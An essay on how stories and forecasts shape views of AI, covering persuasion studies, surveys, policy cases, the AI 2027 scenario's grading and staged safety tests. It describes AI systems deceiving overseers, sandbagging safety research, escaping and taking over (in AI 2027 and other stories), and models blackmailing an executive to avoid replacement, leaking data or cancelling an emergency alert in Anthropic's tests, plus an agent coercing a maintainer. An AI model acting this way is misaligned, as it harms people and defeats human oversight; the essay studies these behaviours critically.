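The best-known explanation comes from Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. They use "transportation" to mean absorption in a story, when a reader's attention, feelings and mental images all centre on it. Absorbed readers become less aware of facts that contradict the story and don't want to stop and argue with it. The events feel a little like personal experience, and readers grow attached to the characters, so what happens to the characters influences them more.

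In the first experiment, 97 students read a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a small girl to death in a shopping centre. Green and Brock told some students it was a newspaper report and others it was a short story. Students who were more absorbed in the story thought such killings were more common. They were also keener to restrict psychiatric patients' freedom, although the evidence for that difference was weaker. Calling the story fiction made almost no difference to how absorbed the students were or what they believed afterwards.

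Perhaps people who already fear violence become more absorbed in stories about it. To test whether absorption itself changes beliefs, Green and Brock later disrupted it. Students read about a boy and his dog starving on an island of ice, and some had to look for words that a nine-year-old wouldn't understand. Those students were less absorbed. On a seven-point scale of agreement with the story's ideas about loyalty and friendship, they averaged 4.65, compared with 4.86 for students who read normally and 4.50 for students who hadn't read the story. Looking for words therefore removed more than half of the story's small effect on beliefs.

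Vivid stories also give people examples that come easily to mind. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit called the availability heuristic. Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, uses it to explain why *The Terminator* comes up whenever people discuss AI. History has few examples of a new technology threatening to end the world, so both experts and the public borrow examples from films. If he is right, the films should matter less as real incidents accumulate.

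### What later experiments found

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments on radio, television and film, with 24,380 participants. Compared with people who saw nothing relevant, audiences moved towards a story's message by about 0.28 standard deviations in their attitudes, 0.32 in their beliefs and 0.21 in their behaviour. A shift of 0.28 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The effects were about as large after a delay as immediately afterwards, and dramas made to entertain worked about as well as dramas made to persuade.

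These averages may be too high for AI films. Effects were smaller in everyday settings than in laboratories and online, and most of the experiments concerned health or prejudice. In 14 direct comparisons, stories didn't clearly persuade people more than plain messages with the same content. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be the size of the audience they attract. AI films do reach a large audience. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS survey in which only 19% of people had seen none of the listed films, which included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

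The mechanism Green and Brock proposed has proved less dependable than the general effect. Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021), in *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, tested the same two messages on three groups of Americans. One message told the story of a couple struggling to find childcare, and the other argued for better childcare policies. Among 1,747 members of the public, the story was less absorbing than the argument and provoked more objections. Among 500 volunteers from an online research site, the story was more absorbing and provoked no more objections. A group of 297 state legislators objected more to the story than to the argument.

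Despite the objections, the story increased support among members of the public who had opposed the policies. But it made legislators less willing to promote them, apparently because it put off Republicans who were already opposed. A film that wins over voters could therefore have the opposite effect on legislators.

### What surveys can and can't show

In their British survey, Cave and colleagues measured how many people had heard of the eight hopes and fears about AI. They also asked how people felt about each one and whether it was likely to come true. People answered these questions on ten-point scales, and the table includes only answers in the top three or bottom three points.

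| Idea | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Immortality | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Dominance | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Gratification | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Obsolescence | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Alienation | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Inhumanity | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Uprising | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

Only two of the four hopes made more people excited than worried. Nearly three times as many people were worried as excited about "the perfect friend", even though the survey described it in wholly positive terms.

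The survey didn't include a question about where people got their ideas, so none of this shows that fiction caused the worry. When 622 people described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction. That count may understate fiction's influence, since people often forget where they picked up an idea. Men were more likely than women to have heard of the uprising (48% to 39%). Cave and colleagues suggest this may be because publishers and studios long aimed science fiction at boys. Another possible reason is that men read more technology news.

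In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) looked more closely at how people use films by asking 60 non-technical students in Budapest to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one. The students described the bad futures vividly, often taking them straight from films. About a third sometimes just named a film, such as *The Matrix*, and assumed the interviewer would understand. Their descriptions of good futures were brief and vague, with better healthcare and more security. Only 15 students said they liked science fiction, so its images also reach people who don't seek it out.

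The students mostly treated the films as exaggerations, but thought milder versions of the same problems could be real. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that people want better futures but lack stories to help them picture one. This is reasonable, but disaster may simply be easier to describe than contentment. If students were just as vague about a good future for farming, films about AI would not explain the vagueness.

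### Do "killer robots" frighten people?

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, call the weapons "killer robots". Opponents accuse the campaigners of using film images to scare the public. In an experiment published in 2018, which they describe in Good Authority, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction and the phrase "killer robots" affect public opinion of these weapons. They showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about weapons and half afterwards, so only the first half had science fiction freshly in mind when they gave their views on weapons. The researchers also varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots".

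Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the keenest viewers were even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first.

The researchers controlled the wording and order of the questions, but not what people had watched before the survey, so the link between viewing and opposition is only a correlation. People who already distrust military technology may enjoy films in which it goes wrong. The stronger reaction among reminded fans is better evidence of an effect, but it depends on a small group. If 100 of the 1,000 were heavy viewers, with 50 reminded and 50 not, the difference in support between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Young and Carpenter don't give the size of the difference in their summary.

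In a separate article, Carpenter argues that campaigners are drawing on a fear people already have, because changing the label doesn't change public support for a ban. The label does seem to affect how the media cover the campaign.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics worry mainly that stories make people afraid of the wrong things. Several specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that popular stories about superintelligence could draw attention away from more pressing problems.

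*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present effects on society, or about its benefits. They were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction. The headlines about catastrophic risk made them more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

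This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one danger automatically drives out worry about another. But the experiments used headlines, which take seconds to read, and a film that holds someone's attention for two hours may have a different effect. The experiments also measured concern, which people can have about several things at once, while parliamentary committees and newspaper editors have limited time and space and must choose which dangers to cover.

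Other recent work also uses journalism instead of fiction. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a "Doomsday" group that reads alarming articles, to check whether one reading session can shift opinions at all. For fiction, a fairer test would randomly assign people to watch *Ex Machina* or a thriller without AI, then question them the next day and again a month later.

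Fear also doesn't necessarily lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate rapid growth, and can't connect the danger with their own lives. Warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health worry them more. In the British survey, too, obsolescence and alienation caused more concern than an uprising.

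### Four cases of influence on governments and companies

A story with no average effect on public opinion could still affect policy if it influenced the president. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter points out that scholars often claim a connection between popular culture and global policy but rarely examine it empirically. The best evidence would show that a decision-maker knew the work, acted because of it, and, hardest to establish, would otherwise have acted differently.

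| Work and decision | Evidence that the work played a part | What would probably have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* and the American directive of 1984 | Strong, because the film prompted the president's question | A similar directive, perhaps later |
| *Mission: Impossible* and the American executive order of 2023 | Weak, because it rests on an aide's remark | The same order |
| Asimov's laws and the European resolution of 2017 | Certain for the wording, weak for the proposals | Much the same proposals |
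| *Her* and ChatGPT's voice in 2024 | Strong for the publicity, disputed for the voice | A talking assistant, perhaps with a different manner |

In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager dials into a military computer, thinks he has found a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on the weekend it opened. A few days later, he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether it could happen. Vessey came back a week later and told him the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145, on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

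Specialists already knew about the danger. The computer scientist Willis Ware had written about it in 1967, and the film's screenwriters had consulted him. The discovery in the summer of 1983 that young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, would probably have raised the same question within months. So the film seems to have brought forward a decision that was likely anyway, by carrying an expert's warning to someone who hadn't heard it. It had much less influence on what the directive said. Officials gave the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, a leading role in protecting civilian government computers as well, and Congress cut that role back in 1987.

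In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), a rogue AI sinks a submarine. When President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched the film at Camp David. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about.

There is little reason to think that the film changed the policy. Reed implied that Biden was already worried, and the dates support this. The White House had published a proposed "AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022. The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023, and by 21 July the White House was announcing that it was preparing an executive order. The order required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and also covered issues such as discrimination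 and the labelling of AI-generated content. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard how AI could clone a voice, which seem likelier influences on an order that covered faked content.

In February 2017, the European Parliament voted 396 to 123 to ask the European Commission for new laws on robots. Parliament said in the resolution that Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics must be regarded as applying to the people who design, make and operate robots, because nobody can turn the laws into computer code. In Asimov's stories, the laws bind the robots instead.

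The resolution sets out Asimov's laws in a footnote, so the members knew of them. But its proposals would stand without them. The practical ones concern liability, insurance and a register of advanced robots, which lawyers could have reached by thinking about cars. The code of conduct for engineers uses principles familiar from medical ethics, such as doing good and avoiding harm.

Science fiction may have had more influence on the resolution's most controversial idea, that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018, and blamed the idea partly on a view of robots that science fiction had distorted. That was their opinion of the parliament members' thinking, and the idea might equally have come from the law on companies, which are already legal persons. The Commission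 didn't adopt the idea.

**OpenAI and *Her*.** In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a fluent and sometimes flirtatious spoken conversation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a single word, "her", the title of Jonze's film about a man who falls in love with his operating system. Many listeners thought one of the voices, Sky, sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who plays the operating system. Johansson said that Altman had asked her the previous September to voice ChatGPT, that she had refused, and that he had approached her agent again two days before the demonstration.

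OpenAI withdrew Sky, but said that the voice belonged to another actress, whom it had cast before contacting Johansson, and was never meant to sound like Johansson's. The approach to Johansson and Altman's post show that he had the film in mind when thinking about the product and how to present it. They don't prove that OpenAI chose Sky because of the film.

Companies would have built talking assistants without Spike Jonze's *Her*. Apple released Siri in 2011, two years before the film. But without the film, OpenAI might have had less reason to associate its product with romance. The company borrowed the appealing part of the story and left out the separation at the end.

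These four cases are famous because someone noticed a connection, so they can't show how often films influence decisions. Reagan watched hundreds of films as president, and there are few anecdotes about the ones that didn't influence his decisions.

### What to do about the Terminator

People who want a more sensible public debate about AI often start by objecting to the pictures used to illustrate it. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from technology, recalls that early on "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She objects to the image because it suggests malice, which she says AI systems don't have.

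The institute has responded by sponsoring competitions for more hopeful stories. One winning television script is set in a town where AI serves every resident equally, until a murder disturbs the peace. Even a story written to show a good future seems to need something to go wrong, which may be partly why the students in Budapest had so few hopeful ones to draw on.

In its 2018 report, the Royal Society called for "a well-founded public dialogue" about AI, which it considered essential to keeping public confidence and gaining the technology's benefits. Cave and colleagues suggest testing whether less extreme stories, real applications of AI, or stories that give the audience an active part in AI's development make people less anxious about it and more able to influence it. In their survey, 62% of people disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and some said that nobody would ever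 ask them. Cheerful films could not address that complaint, but a public dialogue could if somebody acted on what people said.

Frightening images may also do some good. Few people will read a long article about the control of advanced AI, but a familiar image may persuade some to start. Carpenter's observation about media coverage suggests that "killer robots" helped campaigners in this way without making the public more frightened than it already was. Hoes and Gilardi's results also suggest that alarming material needn't reduce concern about other harms.

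This defence works only when the article is about a danger that the picture roughly represents. Cave and colleagues note that British tabloids often put a picture of the Terminator above quite harmless news about AI, where there is no real problem to draw attention to. Above a report on biased loan decisions, the same picture would draw readers' attention to armed robots instead of the bias.

The Future of Life Institute has itself used frightening fiction. In 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones recognise people's faces and kill them. Campaigners showed it to diplomats discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. Its makers wanted to alarm people as much as *The Terminator* does, but with a weapon they thought engineers could soon build.

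## Scenarios written as forecasts

The makers of *Slaughterbots* thought engineers could soon build its drones, but their film gives no date, so nobody can later check how far off they were. Forecasters who write scenarios take more of a risk. They date their events, state their assumptions, give quantities that others can check, and promise to revise the forecast as evidence comes in.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes Chinese spies stealing an AI model in more detail than a thriller would need. The model is about three terabytes, and 25 servers each leak about 4% of it, at under one gigabyte a second so that the traffic doesn't stand out. Each server sends roughly 120 gigabytes, which takes about two minutes. Someone who runs data centres can judge whether this would work, and because the scenario dates the theft to February 2027, readers can check whether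 it happens.

"AI 2027" is written as a forecast but borrows a good deal from fiction. Its leading company, OpenBrain, is invented, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote his co-authors' text to make it more engaging.

### How the authors built the story

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, used to work at OpenAI, where he wrote internal reports on how the race to build human-level AI might unfold. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he left because he thought the company was acting recklessly. In 2021 he had written a shorter scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". It correctly predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, though he and his co-authors say it also got many things wrong. For instance, it gave AI propaganda a large role, but Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* author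 as acknowledging that such propaganda "hasn’t been as effective as feared".

The *AI 2027* team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until it reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies, governments and AI systems and decide what each would do next, and took comments from more than 100 people.

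The story in *AI 2027* is based on separate forecasts. The forecast of when AI can take over programming starts from METR's "time horizon", the length of tasks an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The horizon had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 an AI could succeed 80% of the time at programming tasks that take people years. *AI 2027* treats this as enough for a "superhuman coder", which does everything a company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply.

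For each later milestone, the authors estimate how long people would take to reach it without AI help, then adjust for how much AI speeds up the research. A step that would take people four years takes under five months if research goes ten times as fast. In the story, the speed-up is 1.5 times in early 2026, 10 times in June 2027 and 50 times that September, so it takes nine months to go from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. The authors consider their forecasts up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the later ones, and think the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

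### How the machines learn to deceive

OpenBrain's systems don't start out with a secret plan. Their dishonesty develops over four generations, mainly because training rewards work that looks good.

| System | How it deceives people | What people can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 (late 2025) | It flatters researchers and, in a few rigged demonstrations, hides evidence that it failed | Researchers catch individual cases |
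| Agent-2 (January 2027) | It repeats the company's line on subjects where the company has one | It seems mostly aligned |
| Agent-3 (March 2027) | It uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting and, early in training, makes up data | The lies become rarer, because it is more honest or because it lies better |
| Agent-4 (September 2027) | It sabotages the research most likely to expose it, and plans to make its successor loyal to itself | There are several warning signs but no proof |

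Researchers catch Agent-4 partly by adding random noise to copies of it. Noise should make a model worse at everything, but these copies get better at some safety research, which suggests that Agent-4 had been deliberately doing that work badly. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception when it has no reason to. But the probes sometimes give false alarms, and DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is only two months behind.

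After someone leaks the evidence to the press, a committee of company and government representatives has to decide what to do, and the story splits. In the "race" ending, which the authors wrote first and thought more plausible, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's aims, and the AIs eventually kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems that reason in readable English. People survive, but the committee controls a superintelligence. The authors don't recommend either course. In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence by ten years. The group describes this scenario as a recommendation and not a prediction.

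### Marking the predictions

In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores each quantity by pace, with 100% meaning that it changed as fast as the story predicted. For example, the story has a company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

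| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The authors estimated that overall progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, and judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. The story reaches superintelligence 32 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take about 49 months, until roughly May 2029. The authors expected a further delay because computing power and research staff would grow more slowly.

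The 65% figure comes from averaging within categories such as revenue and computing power, and then across the categories. A plain average of all fifteen predictions gives 75%, but seven of them are about computing power, which the authors thought gave that category too much weight.

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had graded more of the story's predictions and dropped some of the older ones. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that progress was running at 70–90% of the story's pace, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. In the fuller text of the update, Kokotajlo uses about 75% for his own forecast. The least accurate predictions for mid-2026 were social and political. A survey showed no change in how much the public cares about AI, and as far as the authors could tell, China had not merged its AI projects into one as it does in the story.

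The lowest technical score was for "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project told a reader that this was mostly because the original estimate for early 2025 had been too high. A later experiment by METR found that AI tools were slowing experienced programmers down at the time. Revising the starting estimate after the fact makes the pace of progress since then hard to interpret.

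Three months later, reality was ahead of the story on much the same measure. In a report published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They all now expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers good enough to replace all its human ones, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

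METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Outsiders also can't check the main evidence, which Anthropic removed from the published version as commercially sensitive, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of such AI researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

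### Can anyone grade deception and power?

The scores for pace are very weak evidence about whether a real Agent-4 would deceive its makers, because they mostly measure capability and money, and a very capable system could be honest or dishonest. In the story, Agent-3 and Agent-4 also look well behaved in most tests, so good test results would fit both this story and a much happier one. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong.

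The story's predictions about deception in 2025 were easy to get right, because models already flattered people when the authors published it. The authors also predicted that no unprompted incident in real use would be as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. They list a possible counterexample from July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", though users had partly provoked it.

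Some later parts of AI 2027 are easier to check. In March 2027, OpenBrain's models stop writing out all their reasoning and begin passing much of it to themselves as long lists of numbers, called "neuralese". AI 2027 says that if the first AIs to automate research still think in mostly faithful English, its story becomes "importantly different and more optimistic". The looping reported in GPT-6 Astra would be a step towards neuralese, but the model still produces a readable chain of thought.

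The attack on Hugging Face is also hard to score. In the story, OpenBrain's safety team discovers in January 2027 that Agent-2 could hack into servers and evade detection if it tried. The real attack came six months earlier, but the agents hadn't set up a secure base of their own and were mainly focused on a test. A reader could conclude that the story predicted hacking too late, or that it was wrong about how the trouble would start.

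The closer race between American companies matters more to the question of power than its one line in the grading suggests. If several companies were almost level, none would have as much influence over the government as OpenBrain has in the scenario. But OpenBrain hesitates to stop using Agent-4 because a rival is two months behind, and a company with a lead of a few weeks would find stopping even harder.

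### Stories that make different promises

Gwern Branwen's short story "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022) is set in "20XX" and links its technical steps to published machine learning research. During training, an AI comes across writing about machines that turn everything into paperclips, concludes that it may be one of them, and escapes. A specialist can follow the links and judge whether each step is possible. But papers showing that each step is possible don't show that all of them would happen together in one system, and because the story gives no specific year, later events can't show that its timing was wrong.

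In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about people who reason from films. He later wrote an AI takeover story with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which reasons in a form its makers can't read. Sable gets copies of itself out of the company, makes money, recruits people and eventually releases an engineered virus. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the real events would be different, and that they are more confident about who would win than about how. They tell the story because readers find it hard to imagine how a program could hurt anyone. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's earlier complaint as long as readers base their belief in the danger on the rest of the book. Nobody can grade the story as a forecast, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't stand by any of its details.

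A collection of scenarios can show how differently each one might have been written, which is hard to see from a single story. Starting in 2021, the research group AI Impacts collected "vignettes", short histories of the future written to be plausible, and held workshops where people commented on each other's drafts. Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" for one of these workshops. The vignettes contradict one another, so a reader can't believe them all. But if ten vignettes included a takeover and two didn't, that would not mean a takeover was five times as likely as not, since contributors write about whatever interests them.

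The Future of Life Institute's 2022 worldbuilding contest required entrants to describe a world in 2045 where highly capable AI had existed for at least five years and life was going well. They also had to supply a year-by-year timeline, stories of ordinary days, and an account of how people had kept the AI safe. The last requirement was the most useful because it kept entrants from skipping the hard part. Because the rules required a good future, the entries can't show that one is likely, but they may help people who, like the students in Budapest, can picture a bad future much more clearly than a good one.

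### What does the detail buy?

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that vague statements are more likely to be true, but thinks one specific future is worth working out even if it is unlikely. *AI 2027* says that describing the whole scenario makes its authors notice questions they would otherwise miss. The committee's decision is a good example. The claim that people would switch off a dangerous AI sounds less reasonable once a writer has to say who would do it, on what evidence, and what they would expect a rival to do the following week.

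However, a writer can also resolve a contradiction by inventing a detail. If OpenBrain's leaders seem too reckless, the writer can add a rival two months behind to make their choice believable, whether or not a real rival would be that close. As with *Colossus*, each extra event can make the full story more convincing but less probable.

Readers may also remember the story and forget the forecast. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but the authors' model gave a median of December 2028, and Lifland's own median was 2030. They called 2027 the single most likely year, but the most likely year can still be unlikely. If 2027 has a 20% chance and every other year has less, there is still an 80% chance that the event happens in some other year or never. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the top of *AI 2027* to prevent misunderstandings about this. Green and Brock's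 students found a story about equally persuasive whether they thought it was fact or fiction, so a note may not change readers' impression much.

A physicist who writes as titotal made the most detailed criticism of the forecasts in June 2025. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, then all the doublings together take

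4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at a minute or a day. This result depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and little on the data. titotal also noticed that a graph the authors had published didn't match their model, and objected to attaching weak models to a gripping story when some readers were basing life decisions on it.

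The authors corrected the graph, and in July 2025 they made changes to the model that put its median a year and a half later. In December, *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) introduced a new model that put full automation of programming three to five years later than the original had. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August they wrote that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", and had added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo was encouraged that all three gave similar dates. But he had chosen the inputs for all of them, and the authors admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

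In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam criticises the forecasts using data on how people inside OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than tests suggest. He also finds that between June and October, the length of task it could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* had projected. He uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released enough. The latest revision of the *AI 2027* forecast relies heavily on evidence from Anthropic, so both sides could be describing their evidence correctly. Naam's evidence has the advantage that outsiders can examine more of it.

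The authors invited critics to write their own scenarios and planned to give prizes for the best. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) partly does this by listing predictions for the end of 2027, including that "nothing particularly scary happens" and that AI still isn't meaningfully improving itself. These may be more likely to come true than a story with a date for every event, but they can be harder to check. People could disagree about whether the attack on Hugging Face was particularly scary, while it is easy to verify that a company was worth $500 billion in October and not in June.

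## Safety tests that are written as stories

In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 deceives its makers. To learn in advance whether a real AI would do the same, safety researchers write a scene, give a real model a part in it and record what it does. If the scene gives the model an apparent opportunity to misbehave, they call the test a honeypot evaluation.

### Why researchers stage dangerous situations

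Researchers stage the situations that worry them because those situations are rare in records of ordinary use. If one conversation in 100,000 gave a model a real opportunity to blackmail somebody, and the model took one in 100 of those opportunities, blackmail would happen about once in ten million conversations. A researcher who staged the same opportunity 1,000 times would expect to see blackmail about ten times, without hurting anyone.

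Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, wrote 11 staged scenes for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In one, an AI that sorts messages for a chief executive finds one recommending that the company stop using the AI. The first versions typically produced no misbehaviour, so the researchers rewrote them until some appeared. They believe this is common in research on misaligned models.

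### An AI that learns it will be replaced

The best-known scene of this kind comes from Anthropic's study of "agentic misalignment", published in June 2025. The model reads and sends email for an invented company called Summit Bridge. It learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it with another AI, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. Anthropic tested 16 models, including some from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, according to Simon Willison's *Agentic Misalignment*.

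Many models threatened Kyle without being told to. The Decoder reports that in a text-only version of the scene, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 96% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash came close, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did it 80% of the time. Some models used the affair in other ways. Claude emailed Kyle's wife, and Gemini sent the incriminating messages to the whole company. In other scenes, models leaked confidential information to a rival company or cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved someone's life.

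Anthropic varied the scene to find out what caused the blackmail. A threat to replace the model or reduce its autonomy was enough on its own, and so was a conflict between the model's goals and those of its developers.

In comments quoted by thezvi in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch, who led the study, said he went through hundreds of prompts before Claude resorted to blackmail. He had to make the chief executive unreachable, have other employees try and fail to change Kyle's mind, and set a deadline for the replacement. Each detail helped "to funnel models toward seeing harmful actions as their only option". The 96% blackmail rate therefore applies to one carefully built scene, and is almost no evidence of how often an AI would blackmail people in an ordinary office.

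### Does the model just complete the plot?

On one view, the model in the Summit Bridge test is completing a plot, and the result is better evidence of how Anthropic writes than of what the model aims to do. A language model has learned to predict what comes next from an enormous number of stories, and playwrights have a rule, usually credited to Chekhov, that a gun on the wall in the first act must go off by the last. Summit Bridge's emails contain an affair, a deadline and a boss nobody can reach, and almost every detail points to blackmail. A real executive's inbox would be mostly invoices and meetings.

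*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a similar objection to research on scheming AI in general. It compares this research with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, in which researchers assumed they would know language when they saw it. It argues that many studies of scheming use elaborate fictional scenes that seem designed to encourage unethical behaviour, and then report that behaviour as evidence of scheming.

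Anthropic now largely accepts this account of the mechanism. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company traced and greatly reduced the blackmail, and says that Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. But a real threat is still harmful, even if an agent sends it because it expects one at that point in a story.

The blogger nostalgebraist, who had called the study "deeply, offensively unserious work", tested the objection by rewriting the scene. In the new versions, the company was switching one product from Claude to an OpenAI model, and the staff behaved more professionally. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in only one of 30 runs, but it still often schemed to avoid being replaced. The blogger found this more alarming than the original results.

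One line of the instructions told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When nostalgebraist removed the line from one of the rewritten scenes, the scheming disappeared, but in the original scene models still blackmailed without it. Wyatt Walls, a commenter whom thezvi quotes, worried that a single line could make so much difference, because many real instructions will be badly written.

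Lynch was most surprised that prompts he had developed on Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked unchanged on models from four other companies. thezvi thinks this makes the behavior much less likely to be a quirk of one model. That seems right, but the models may still have been completing a plot, because they were all trained on much the same stories.

The main reply to the objection is that a deployed agent may encounter such a scene too. Companies already give agents access to email, and real emails sometimes discuss affairs and plans to replace software. At least one similar incident has happened outside a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. When a matplotlib maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure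 him into accepting it. One incident can't show how common such behaviour is, but it shows that an agent can attempt coercion without a scene written by Anthropic.

A model that misbehaves only in melodramatic scenes is still a security risk, because people can write such scenes on purpose. If a certain plot makes an email agent act against its owner, a criminal could send the agent a few invented messages that supply that plot.

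### Scenes chosen because they work

Rewriting a scene until a model misbehaves is a reasonable way to show that it can misbehave, but a poor way to find out why, because of what Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs whatever the wording of the test, and a threat to replace it makes no difference. A researcher tries 100 wordings that all include the threat, and runs each ten times. The chance that at least one wording will produce misbehaviour in three or more of its ten runs, by luck, is nearly 70%. If the researcher keeps that wording, removes the threat and tests again, the rate will probably fall back to about 5%, and the threat will wrongly appear to have caused a large increase.

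Running the chosen scene again with the threat would expose this kind of luck, but it would not show whether the wording works only in combination with the threat it was written for. Anthropic's comparisons have this weakness because Lynch adjusted the details to get blackmail from a model under threat, and nobody put the same effort into a scene without a threat.

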